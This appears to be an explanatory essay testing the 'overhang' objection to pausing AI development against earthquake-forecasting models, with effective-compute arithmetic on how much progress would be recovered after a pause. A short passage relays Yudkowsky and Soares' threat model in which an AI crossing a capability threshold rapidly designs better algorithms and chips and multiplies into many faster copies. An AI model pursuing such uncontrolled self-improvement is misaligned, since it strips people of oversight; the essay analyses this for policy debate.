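# Would an AI pause store up a later jump? The overhang argument tested against earthquake forecasting

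## The claim that a pause stores up a later jump

The overhang argument is an objection to proposals for pausing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is that if governments banned companies for five years from building any AI system more capable than today's best, chip makers, whom the ban would not cover, would keep improving their products, and researchers would keep finding better methods. When the ban ended, the same money would buy several times as much computing power as before, and developers would know how to get more out of it. They would then progress faster than they did before the ban, and perhaps within a few months they would reach the level they would have reached without it. Five years of change would arrive in those few months, which may be harder to cope with than the same change spread over five years.

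What builds up in this story is the overhang: the gain in capability that developers could make quickly if a restriction ended, because inputs grew while the restriction held back their use. A pause, here, is a halt to the development of more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until some condition holds. (Pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development that people debated in 2026, stops short of a halt.)

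Developers train a modern AI system by feeding text, images and other data to a very large mathematical model while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total calculation this takes, which depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same performance with less calculation. Since a developer can gain from either, researchers often combine them into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Three times the training compute with algorithms twice as efficient gives six times the effective compute. The frontier is the set of most capable systems at a given moment, and a pause usually targets whatever would advance it. Finished systems also need computing power to run, and the oldest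 version of the overhang argument concerns this use rather than training.

Seismologists have a similar account of how pressure is stored before an earthquake. The plates of the Earth's outer shell slide past one another at a few centimetres a year. Where two blocks of rock meet at a fault, friction can lock them together for decades or centuries while the plates keep moving, so the rock on either side bends and stores energy. When the stress overcomes the friction, the two sides slip past each other, by metres in a large earthquake, and the rock springs back towards its unbent shape. The geophysicist Harry Fielding Reid proposed this theory, called elastic rebound, after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, using surveys of how the ground beside the San Andreas fault had shifted. A locked fault's slip deficit is the plate movement it has not yet taken up by slipping. At three centimetres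 a year, a century of locking leaves a deficit of three metres. In the overhang argument, chips take the place of the plates and a ban takes the place of the friction.

### From takeoff speed to pauses

The word "overhang" entered the debate without reference to a pause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in a short article, *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014). The article supposes that computing power keeps doubling while the software for human-like general intelligence proves extremely hard to write. When somebody finally writes it, a vast stock of cheap hardware already exists. Copies of the new AI spread across that hardware, soon outnumber humans, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. The research group AI Impacts defines the term in the same way. Its *Hardware overhang* contrasts this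 with the case where the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI is rare at first.

Bostrom's subject was takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and how long that passage would last. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* (2014) give the model from his book as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

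Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Hardware was rated as potentially low in recalcitrance, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. A participant in the discussion under those notes raised what still looks like the right objection, asking why developers would not already have used hardware on the way to human level if it is cheap and helpful. The participant thought overhangs of this kind were one-time gains that developers had probably used up by then.

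That is a good reply to the claim that an overhang forms by itself, but it doesn't rule out one created by law, because a ban would be the missing reason for useful hardware to go unused.

The idea became an argument about policy in February 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the company's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. The passage that readers quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* describes short timelines with a slow takeoff as the safest prospect, partly because AGI arriving early would mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Readers disagreed about what this meant. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to spend more on computing, which looks like a large overhang. Another took Altman to mean that after a ten-year delay,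 hardware would be good enough to run AGI on a small cluster or even a laptop. The exchange produced a distinction that much later writing blurs. AGI could be ten years away because it takes ten years of continuous work, or because developers sit idle for ten years and then build it quickly, but only the idleness lets the available inputs grow far beyond what developers are using.

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), two writers with no connection to OpenAI then tried to reconstruct the company's reasoning as charitably as they could. They explicitly linked it to pauses, writing that a moratorium on large training runs translates directly into a larger compute overhang. They did not fully accept the case.

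The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the fullest case against a pause that September, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose 2023). She observed that most pause proposals cover software but not hardware research, because the same chips are used for games, commerce and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and if the pause ends all at once, the whole gain becomes available for training immediately. The five-year ban described above would store up a fourfold gain. A six-month pause, which the Future of Life Institute's open letter had asked for that spring, would store up about 15 per cent. Considering hardware prices alone, the argument therefore has force against long pauses but very little against short ones.

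Belrose added that existing models would keep improving during a pause, since cheaper hardware lets them try many answers and check their own work. She counted this against pausing, but it would also reduce the later jump, because people would already be used to those gains when the pause ended.

Twelve years after his book, Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, including an overhang. In that scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and its end brings explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been, in a world that has had no practice with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where no one can govern them. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes,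 and he does not reject pausing altogether. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

In spring 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little or no overhang now. He says the technical breakthroughs came about as early as the hardware of the day allowed, so a shortage of machines has kept progress gradual and confined it to large, visible companies. He considers this lucky and doubts that it would survive a stop and a restart. He implies that a pause would create an overhang but does not explain how. He was attacking a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban the construction of data centres, which house the chips. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* reports that legislators had introduced similar moratoria in at least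 twelve states. A ban on data centres limits the supply of computing power, one of the inputs to AI progress, so it should store up a smaller jump than a ban on training would.

The obstacle that keeps hardware idle changed over these twelve years. In the 2014 version, nobody knew how to write the program. In the later versions, developers already have programs that work and improve with scale, but a ban holds them back. The difference affects how large a jump to expect. Discovering how to write the program could take the world from no human-level AI to millions of copies of one. When a ban ends, developers do more of what they did before, and the most obvious thing they can recover is the progress they missed. Expecting the alarming 2014 scenario at the end of a five-year ban therefore requires a further assumption, that some decisive threshold lies within that missed progress.

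### Four premises and two conclusions

The case against pausing rests on four premises:

1. Inputs keep growing during the pause.
2. Developers can turn those inputs into capability quickly afterwards.
3. The restriction ends abruptly.
4. Delayed, fast progress is worse than the same progress spread out.

Writers on both sides tend to argue about whether inputs would grow, which is the easiest of the four to grant if a ban covers only training. It is less certain that developers would quickly turn those inputs into better models. After a pause, progress might jump back to its old trend, or it might resume from where it stopped at its usual speed. Belrose's own essay supports this doubt. In arguing that takeoff will be slow by default, she notes that capability grows as a power law in training compute, with sharply diminishing returns. If so, a 16-fold stock of computing power would produce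 much less than a 16-fold improvement.

Belrose concedes that phasing out the pause gradually would shrink the jump, though the hardware that developers may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. She does not expect a careful phase-out, because by then the timing would be a political fight and cheap hardware would make the ban harder to enforce every year.

The preference for gradual change has the widest support. The usual reason, given in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, is that a gradual transition lets people, policymakers and institutions see what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The two writers who reconstructed the company's reasoning go further, arguing that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it because safety researchers would by then have very powerful systems to experiment on, governments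 mostly legislate in response to what already exists, and the public learns about AI by using it.

People draw two conclusions from these premises, one much stronger than the other. Belrose draws the stronger one, that a pause does net harm because the overhang would add more catastrophic risk than the extra safety research could remove. She also opposes a well-enforced global pause, for the separate reason that enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny. The weaker conclusion is that a pause helps less than it seems to, because part of the time it gains is lost afterwards.

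A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two are. Let a pause last *P* months, and let *c* be the catch-up fraction, the share of the forgone progress that developers can recover quickly afterwards, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts as an equal step. The pause adds *P* months at today's level of capability. The catch-up then removes about *cP* months that the world would have spent at the levels it now rushes through. If a month at those higher levels is worth *w* times a month today, the net gain is

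*P* − *wcP* = *P*(1 − *wc*)

The weak conclusion holds whenever *c* is above zero, but the strong one requires *wc* to be greater than 1. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that hardware and algorithms matter about equally, so that a pause in research alone gains six months now but loses three later. That makes *c* one half, and the pause does harm only if later months are worth more than twice as much as present ones. Another commenter estimated that for alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), time during takeoff is worth ten times as much as time before it. If *w* is ten, the pause does harm once *c* exceeds a tenth. Both figures are guesses, and the calculation leaves out any danger from the abruptness itself. Still, the disagreement is about the size of *wc*, and a critic of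 pausing who shows only that some catch-up would occur has established just the weak conclusion.

### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and expect that anyone who builds superintelligence in the near future will kill everybody. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the claim that developers should hurry to keep the overhang small. Their main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand smarter AIs thinking thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room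 for such gains because a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human being uses about as much as a large light bulb. They add that where training is the bottleneck, an overhang appears even without a pause, because the machines that trained the AI can run many copies of it once training ends.

They also reject the idea that gradual exposure makes people safe. They argue that nobody knows how to grow an AI that reliably cares about what its designers want, and that growing more AIs sooner does not provide that knowledge. They call the inference from an overhang to a need for haste practically a non sequitur.

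This argument is effective against the advice to race, but less so against the narrower claim that a temporary pause stores up a later jump. If a threshold exists, a world that reaches it with five years of extra chips is presumably worse off than one that reaches it without them. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they want a treaty with no end date, not a temporary pause. Their treaty would also cover computing infrastructure and research into algorithms, so it would prevent both the growth of inputs and the abrupt ending. Only people who want a ban that broad can give this answer.

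Lastly, they charge that Altman used the overhang to justify speed in 2023, then showed that this was only an excuse by rushing to build far more computing hardware. They are referring to his plan, reported in February 2024, to raise up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024) compared the plan with his statement a year earlier that a larger supply of compute makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. Altman rejected the criticism. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, quotes him contrasting those who "grind to help secure our collective future" with those who write newsletters about why it will fail.

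The charge holds for overhang in Bostrom's original sense, because more chips in the world means more hardware available to whoever writes the decisive program. It is weaker for the sense that matters to a pause, because chips that developers use as soon as they arrive are not being stored up, and a company could consistently want more chips and no ban on using them. Altman's conduct is a reason to distrust him as a witness, but it has no bearing on whether the four premises are true.

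### Why earthquakes

Nobody has yet imposed a general pause on frontier AI and then lifted it, so the argument has no direct test. Writers have instead looked for jumps in other technologies that stopped and restarted. Earthquake science has a theory of the same form, with a long record of forecasts.

Elastic rebound is a good theory, because surveyors can measure the bending of the rock and the energy of an earthquake must have a source. It also seems to imply that a fault grows more dangerous the longer it has been quiet. Reid suggested setting a line of markers across a fault and watching for the strain to return. Later seismologists published forecasts of the sizes and dates of earthquakes on named stretches of fault, which colleagues could check against what happened. Many of these forecasts failed and some did well, although hardly anyone doubted that the strain was there.

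The comparison with earthquakes is imperfect. Plates move regardless of what happens at the fault, but companies build chips largely because they expect to use them, and might build fewer under a ban. A fault also slips under its own load, whereas a pause ends when people decide to end it or stop obeying it. Belrose's point about enforcement narrows this second difference, since cheaper hardware would make the ban harder to enforce. The comparison applies most directly to the difference between two easily confused claims, that something is building up and that its release will have a particular size and timing. Seismologists can infer from the loading of a locked fault that it must eventually slip, but not when the next earthquake will come or how large it will be. Likewise, chip improvements during a ban would not determine how much capability would arrive when the ban ends, or how fast.

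## Models with memory, models without, and what each predicts

Seismologists have built several mathematical models on the idea of stored strain, and the models differ on what a long quiet spell means. Some predict when the next earthquake will come, and others predict how large it will be. The overhang argument is about the size of a jump, while calling a fault "overdue" is a claim about timing, so the two kinds of model need to be considered separately before either is applied to AI.

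### How the chance of an earthquake changes with waiting

Models of timing start from the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. USGS's *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's forecast for the San Francisco Bay region, builds it from two other functions. The density *f*(*t*) gives the relative likelihood of each possible interval between earthquakes, and the survivor function *F*(*t*) is the probability that an interval lasts at least *t* years. The hazard rate is

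*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / *F*(*t*)

The division matters because few intervals may last to a given age, so few can end at it. Hardly anyone dies at 105, for example, but the hazard rate for people who reach 105 is very high.

In the Poisson model, the hazard rate never changes. An earthquake is as likely on the day after the last one as on a day two centuries later. If earthquakes come every *m* years on average, the hazard rate is 1/*m*, and the chance of an earthquake in the next *s* years is 1 − e^(−*s*/*m*). For a fault with a mean interval of 100 years, the chance in the next 30 years is 26 per cent, however long the fault has been quiet. USGS kept this model as a baseline but pointed out that it omits the most basic physics, since a fault that has just released its stress must rebuild it before slipping again.

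A renewal model restores that physics in a simple way. The hazard rate depends only on the time since the last earthquake, which resets the clock, and each interval is an independent draw from a single probability distribution. (Some newer models also take earlier earthquakes into account. Northwestern University's *Forecasting earthquakes that get off schedule* (2023) compares them to a bus that tends to come sooner after it has once been late.)

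Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999), in *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, introduced the renewal model that American forecasters went on to use, the Brownian passage time model. After each earthquake, the state of the fault starts from a ground level and rises at a steady rate, while random disturbances push it up and down. When the state first reaches a fixed threshold, the fault slips and the state falls back to the ground level. Two numbers describe the resulting intervals. One is their mean, *m*. The other is the aperiodicity, *a*, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, so that a perfectly regular fault has an *a* of zero. The density is

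*f*(*t*) = √(*m* / (2π*a*²*t*³)) × exp(−(*t* − *m*)² / (2*a*²*mt*))

Ellsworth and colleagues studied 37 series of repeated earthquakes, ranging from tremors too small to feel up to magnitude 9.2, and suggested 0.5 as a working value of *a* for faults of every kind. They warned that a series of three to ten earthquakes, the usual record for a fault, is too short to estimate either the mean interval or *a* well. With a mean of 100 years and an *a* of 0.5, 95 per cent of intervals would last between 36 and 226 years.

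The hazard rate in this model is zero immediately after an earthquake. It rises to a peak, then falls towards a constant level of 1/(2*a*²*m*), which for the same fault is 2 per cent a year, twice the Poisson rate. The table compares the probability of an earthquake in the next 30 years under the two models.

| Years since the last earthquake | Poisson | Brownian passage time, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
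| 0 | 26% | 1% |
| 50 | 26% | 34% |
| 100 | 26% | 46% |
| 200 | 26% | 49% |
| Very long | 26% | approaches 45% |

The chance of an earthquake changes mostly in the early years after the last one. USGS likens the model to a delayed Poisson process, in which no earthquake can happen for a while and the chance is then roughly constant. A fault that has gone 200 years without an earthquake is much more likely to slip than one that slipped last year, but hardly more likely than one that slipped a century ago.

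The hazard rate levels off even though the loading never stops, because a long silence is also evidence about the fault. If a fault that ruptures every 100 years on average has been quiet for 300, random disturbances have probably set it back, and it is unlikely to be as close to its threshold as 300 years of steady loading would suggest. Each further quiet year adds both load and evidence of such a setback. Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg (2002) showed in *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes* that the hazard rate settles above the Poisson rate if *a* is less than about 0.71 and below it if *a* is greater, so after a long silence a very irregular fault is somewhat less likely to rupture than the Poisson model predicts.

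Other renewal models give quite different forecasts for long waits. The hazard rate eventually falls back to zero under a lognormal distribution of intervals, which earlier working groups used, but rises without limit under some versions of the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the failure of machine parts. The models give similar forecasts up to about the mean interval and diverge after it, and Ellsworth and colleagues judged the records too short to choose between them. So even someone who accepts that strain builds up and that earthquakes reset it may not know whether a fault that has been quiet for twice its usual interval is growing more dangerous.

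### How large the next earthquake will be

Taken literally, the Brownian model implies that every earthquake is the same size, because the state always falls from the same threshold to the same ground level. Two other models each keep only one of those levels fixed.

*QuakeCaster, an Earthquake Physics Demonstration and Exploration Tool* (Linton and Stein, 2012) describes a device for teaching earthquake physics. A reel winds in a line at a steady speed, and the line pulls on a rubber band attached to a block of granite resting on a rough tile. The block stays put while the band stretches, then jerks forward.

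Suppose the block always lets go at the same pull but slides a different distance each time. After a long slide the band is slack, and the reel takes a long time to tighten it again. This is the time-predictable model, in which strain has a fixed upper limit, so the larger the last earthquake, the longer the wait for the next. To forecast the date, a seismologist divides the slip in the last earthquake by the rate at which the plates move. A fault that slipped three metres and loads at three centimetres a year should slip again in about a century, but the model doesn't predict how far.

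Shimazaki and Nakata (1980) proposed this model in *Time-predictable recurrence model for large earthquakes*, using evidence from three places in Japan. The evidence included old measurements of the water depth at Murotsu, where earthquakes had repeatedly moved the sea floor. The time between two earthquakes was roughly proportional to the movement in the earlier one, not the later one.

In the slip-predictable model, the block lets go at a different pull each time but always slides until the band has slackened to the same tension, which represents a fixed lower limit on strain. Each slide takes up everything the reel has wound in since the last one, so the longer the wait, the larger the next earthquake. At three centimetres a year, a wait of 100 years gives three metres of slip and 200 years gives six. The lower limit need not be zero, and Linton and Stein note that in real earthquakes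 the stress drops by much less than the total.

The slip-predictable model does not predict when an earthquake will happen. To forecast with it, Kiremidjian and Anagnos (1984) had to add a separate probability law for the waiting times in *Stochastic Slip-Predictable Model for Earthquake Occurrences*. The size of the earthquake also need not grow in proportion to the wait. In *Laboratory constraints on models of earthquake recurrence*, Beeler, Tullis and colleagues (2014) made rock surfaces stick and slip and found that the drop in stress grew only with the logarithm of the wait. Waiting ten times as long therefore adds a fixed amount to the drop instead of multiplying it by ten. They call this a nonlinear slip-predictable model.

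Neither simple model has performed well when tested against data. Rubinstein, Ellsworth and colleagues (2012), in *Fixed recurrence and slip models better predict earthquake behavior*, rejected both as guides to the next earthquake. The models are still useful here because each isolates one of the claims that people tend to combine when they say "pressure is building".

### When one earthquake brings on another

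Clustering models treat an earthquake as a trigger for more earthquakes, whereas the models with memory described so far treat it as a release of stress. The best known is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, which *The influence of stress release on the spatial and magnitude distribution* (Petrillo, Lippiello and colleagues, 2025) describes as a branching process. Background earthquakes arrive at random, as in the Poisson model. Each can set off others nearby soon afterwards, and those can set off more. The hazard rate is therefore highest right after an earthquake and falls over time, the reverse of what a renewal model predicts.

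The usual clustering model has memory for the timing of earthquakes but not for their size. It draws every earthquake's magnitude from the same distribution, whether or not the earthquake was triggered and whatever the stress on the fault. Petrillo and colleagues point out the absurd consequence that the next large earthquake is most likely to start exactly where the last one did, even though the rock there has just released its strain.

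Clustering and elastic rebound can both be true, since a fault may produce aftershocks for months and still need a century to rebuild stress. In *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, Field, Biasi and colleagues treated them as separate processes and expected to need both. They found that without some form of elastic relaxation, a clustering model produces large triggered earthquakes on the same stretch of fault more often than they occur in nature.

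### The overhang argument as a slip-predictable model

In the overhang argument, the pause corresponds to the wait between earthquakes. Unused inputs grow during the pause as stress builds on a fault, and the burst of progress afterwards corresponds to the slip. The argument is about how large that burst would be. It doesn't predict when a pause would end, and under a five-year ban that date is already set. The most similar earthquake model is therefore the slip-predictable one.

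The resemblance extends to the fixed lower limit. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the burst as lasting until capabilities have returned to their previous trend. By then, developers have used up everything the pause stored and have only the slack they would have had without it. The jump is therefore proportional to the length of the pause, just as slip is proportional to the time since the last earthquake. A legal expiry date also fits the model, because it ends the pause regardless of how large the stock has grown. If governments instead abandoned pauses whenever the potential gain became too tempting, the stock would have something like an upper limit, and the time-predictable model would apply as well.

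AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also treats an overhang as a size, which could be expressed in orders of magnitude of training compute. The overhang exists whether or not anyone ever lifts the restriction. The essay considers two outcomes for a lab that resumes. The lab could catch up with the old trend, which corresponds to the slip-predictable model, or it could continue at the old rate, so that everything after the pause comes later by the pause's full length, which is memoryless progress. AI Impacts expects a result between the two, which here means a catch-up fraction between 0 and 1.

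If AI pauses followed the pattern Beeler and colleagues found in the laboratory, that fraction would shrink as pauses grew longer. The jump would be larger after ten years than after one, but far less than ten times larger. Anyone who scaled up evidence from a short pause could then badly overestimate the jump after a long one.

"Memoryless" has two senses here that are easy to run together. For seismologists it usually describes timing: in the Poisson model, the length of the wait has no bearing on when the next earthquake comes. In memoryless progress it describes size: the length of the pause has no bearing on how fast capabilities rise afterwards. (To confuse matters further, Rubinstein and colleagues apply the word to renewal models, because in those the size of the last earthquake makes no difference to the forecast.)

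How long a pause has already lasted could affect its chance of ending without affecting the size of the jump that follows, or the reverse. A pause that depends on a narrow majority in a legislature, for example, might have the same small chance of collapsing every month. The timing of its end would then be memoryless, but the jump could still be larger the later it comes. If a pause has a fixed expiry date, its end is predictable, but progress might resume at its ordinary speed. A failed forecast of when a fault would slip is therefore most relevant to when a pause might break down. The evidence closest to the overhang argument comes from comparing the waits between earthquakes with the size of the earthquakes that followed.

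Even if neither faults nor AI progress has memory, a fault still produces sudden slips of unpredictable size, whereas AI progress need not involve any sudden step.

Clustering also has a counterpart in AI, one that would make a jump after a pause less likely. AI Impacts lists several ways progress feeds further progress: AI tools speed up research, products bring in revenue, and impressive results attract investment and talent. A pause would interrupt these loops. If they account for much of the present pace, a long pause would leave developers with less momentum, so AI Impacts regards the loops as a further reason to doubt a full catch-up. An industry could have both large stocks of unused chips and weak momentum.

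### A growing stock and an uninformative wait

The slip-predictable model requires strain to build up between earthquakes and each earthquake to bring it down to the same level. If the second condition fails, the time since the last earthquake is almost no help in predicting the size of the next one, even if strain accumulates steadily.

A fault can produce a larger earthquake after a shorter wait, even if it loads at a constant rate and releases only the deficit that plate motion has built up. For example, a fault that loads at three centimetres a year and always slips when its deficit reaches four metres will take 100 years to reach that limit if its last earthquake left one metre unreleased. If it then slips by one and a half metres, two and a half metres remain, and it needs only 50 years to reach the limit again. This time it could slip by the full four metres.

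The general case takes only a little algebra. Let *u* be the deficit at which the fault slips and *r* the deficit that remains afterwards, and let both vary independently from one earthquake to the next. The strain added during a wait is this earthquake's *u* minus the previous earthquake's *r*, while the slip is this earthquake's *u* minus its own *r*. The two share only *u*, so the correlation between the wait and the slip that follows it is

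variance of *u* / (variance of *u* + variance of *r*)

If the lower limit is fixed, *r* does not vary, the correlation is 1, and the fault is slip-predictable. If the upper limit is fixed, the correlation is zero, as in the example. By the same reasoning, the correlation between a slip and the wait after it is the variance of *r* divided by the same sum. The two correlations therefore add up to 1, so a fault that is more predictable in one way is less predictable in the other. When the two limits vary equally, both correlations are one half, and the length of a wait accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the next slip.

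Real faults can behave this way. Weldon, Scharer and colleagues (2004) dug trenches across the San Andreas fault near Wrightwood, California. They inferred that the fault had carried strain through several earthquakes, and that the wait before an earthquake was a poor guide to how far the fault slipped in it.

One response is to track the stock itself instead of the time since the last event. Varini, Rotondi and colleagues (2016), in *Stress release model and proxy measures of the earthquake size*, used a model of this kind for regions of Italy. The stress at time *t* is

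*X*(*t*) = *X*₀ + *ρt* − *S*(*t*)

where *X*₀ is the starting level, *ρ* the loading rate and *S*(*t*) the total that all earthquakes so far have released. The hazard rate rises exponentially with *X*. A small earthquake barely lowers it, and a very large one lowers it for a long time. Two regions that have both been quiet for 50 years can therefore face quite different risks. The starting level is unknown, however, and the forecaster has to estimate it along with everything else from a catalogue of past earthquakes.

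Knowing the stock exactly would still not be enough to predict the timing if the threshold varied. Petrillo and colleagues simulated a fault in which every point has its own breaking strength, redrawn each time that point slips. They could read the stress at every point at any moment, which geologists cannot do on a real fault. The more stressed regions were more likely to host the next large earthquake, but earlier work with the same simulator had found that stress levels could not be used to predict its precise date.

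For AI, the key quantity is *r*, the part of the stock that developers fail to use soon after a pause ends. If *r* varied widely between pauses, depending on the money, data or engineering skill available at the time, longer pauses would not reliably produce larger jumps, even if chips had piled up throughout.

Faults and AI also differ in what happens to the unused part. On a fault it remains as strain, and because slip must keep up with the plates in the long run, a small release now means more later. No such rule applies to AI, where developers may use an overhang in full, in part or not at all. If they recover only half the progress they missed, they may make up the rest later or stay permanently behind the path they would otherwise have taken.

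## How large a stored jump could be, and how fast it could be released

A large earthquake is over within minutes, so a seismologist who knows how far a fault will slip hardly needs to estimate how long the slip will take. After a pause, AI developers would need months or years to turn spare chips and untried ideas into better models. The same chips and ideas could therefore produce a sharp burst of progress or a mild one, depending on how much of the missed progress developers recover and how quickly.

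### Two curves and a fraction between them

AI Impacts draws the two extremes as curves. On the first, developers return to the path they would have followed without the pause, which is a catch-up fraction of 1. On the second, they continue at their old rate from where they stopped, which is a fraction of 0. A company that pauses alone would keep its lead over its rivals on the first curve and use it up on the second.

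A thought experiment helps to tell the curves apart. Suppose somebody in 2018 had trained a model with as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then progress comes mostly from computing power, and a developer with enough chips can jump ahead. If it would have been much worse, progress depends on what developers learn in the intervening years, and a pause interrupts at least some of that learning.

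Effective compute turns the fraction into something one can calculate:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is the computing power of the chips that train the leading model, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. A ban on training more capable models holds *E* where it was when the ban began. Meanwhile chip makers may deliver more chips than any permitted training run can use, and researchers may publish methods that nobody can yet apply at full scale. The stored growth is the growth in available chips multiplied by the growth in known methods, and the catch-up fraction is

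*c* = log(stored growth) / log(forgone growth)

On this scale, a tenfold gain is halfway to a hundredfold gain. If every rate is steady, the fraction is the same for a one-year pause as for a five-year pause, because the length of the pause cancels out of the formula. The logarithm of the jump then grows in proportion to the wait, as slip does in the slip-predictable model.

### An example with invented numbers

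The rates in this example are invented round numbers. Without a pause, available computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. During a two-year pause, chip makers sell less, so computing power only doubles each year. Researchers cannot try their ideas on large models, so efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.5 a year. After two years, computing power has grown by a factor of 4 and efficiency by a factor of 2.25, so the stored growth is a factor of 9. Without the pause, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 81. Since 9 is the square root of 81, the catch-up fraction is one half.

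Ordinary growth also resumes when the pause ends, and would triple effective compute in six months. If developers release the whole stock in the same six months, they gain another factor of nine, for a total of 27. Because 27 is three cubed, the logarithmic growth rate triples, and developers make 18 months of ordinary progress in six. If the release takes two years instead, ordinary growth contributes a factor of 81 and the stock again contributes nine, so the growth rate is only 50% higher than usual. Either way, developers finish one year behind where they would have been without a pause.

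We can check these rates against published estimates. *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. For algorithms, *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a gain of about three times a year from the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year for training, with an 80 per cent interval from two to fifty.

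Together these figures suggest that effective compute for training grows by a factor of 15 to 50 a year, well above the ninefold growth in the example. If the stock still grew threefold a year during a pause, the catch-up fraction would be about 0.4 for 15-fold normal growth and 0.3 for 50-fold growth. A pause forgoes more progress when AI normally advances faster, so the stock must also grow faster for developers to recover the same share. The growth rates during a pause are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has observed a general pause and measured them.

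### How much of the growth is money

Developers can use more computing power because chips get better or because they spend more, and lately spending has been the larger part. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5 times a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys rises 1.49 times. A company that kept its budget fixed through a two-year pause would find that its money bought 2.2 times as much computing power at the end. Ordinary growth in training compute would have been 25-fold, so on the logarithmic scale better value accounts for only a quarter of it. (Belrose's older figure for general hardware implied a fourfold gain over a five-year ban. At Epoch AI's rate the gain would be about sevenfold.)

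The other three quarters depend on whether investors would make up the missed increases in spending all at once. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a ramp-up phase, in which developers keep raising what they spend on a training run, from a ramped-up phase, in which spending has reached its ceiling and further growth comes mainly from cheaper hardware. Gloor argues that training large models now to slow later progress makes sense only if transformative AI lies beyond the ramp-up. If it would arrive during the ramp-up, developers could scale up quickly anyway, and hurrying mostly makes the danger arrive sooner. Training costs are still growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, so the ramp-up does not seem to be over.

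### A stock that buys speed

In the invented example, developers add the stock to effective compute all at once. The stock might instead speed up their research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

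Suppose developers pause for 12 months at the start of this period. When they resume, they have four times as much computing power as at the start and work twice as fast as they would have then. There is no jump on the day the pause ends, and they reach the next milestone a full year late. But each later milestone takes less time than it would have without the pause. By Gan's formula, they make up about seven months and finish only about five months late. After a two-year pause, they would complete the 18 months of work in only about six and a half months and finish about twelve and a half months late.

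These rates are also illustrative, but the assumptions favor the overhang argument, because the pause does not slow the supply of chips at all. Developers still recover only about half of the lost time, because doubling computing power less than doubles the speed of research. A companion paper, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a country six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both stop for two years and the follower then secretly resumes, it needs 5.74 months. Its own research would by then run four times as fast, but extra chips do not speed up its copying from the leader, and that copying would still supply about half of its progress when it resumes.

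### Whether the inputs would keep growing

Critics of the overhang argument doubt that so much would build up. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, grants that a spike would not be very surprising if a pause held back one input while everything else continued as before. But it argues that a pause on large training runs would make nearly every input less worth paying for. Investors would put less into chip design and chip factories, companies would hire fewer researchers and build fewer of the tools that large training runs need, and fewer people would enter the field. Any one of these shortfalls could be a bottleneck to progress after the restart.

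The essay goes too far in treating the chip shortage of 2023 as very strong evidence that no sharp jump would follow a pause. Developers wanted more chips than factories could make, and a pause during which deliveries continued would narrow that gap. The shortage better supports the narrower claim that nobody can expand the supply of chips quickly, so any chips left unbuilt during a pause would be missing afterwards.

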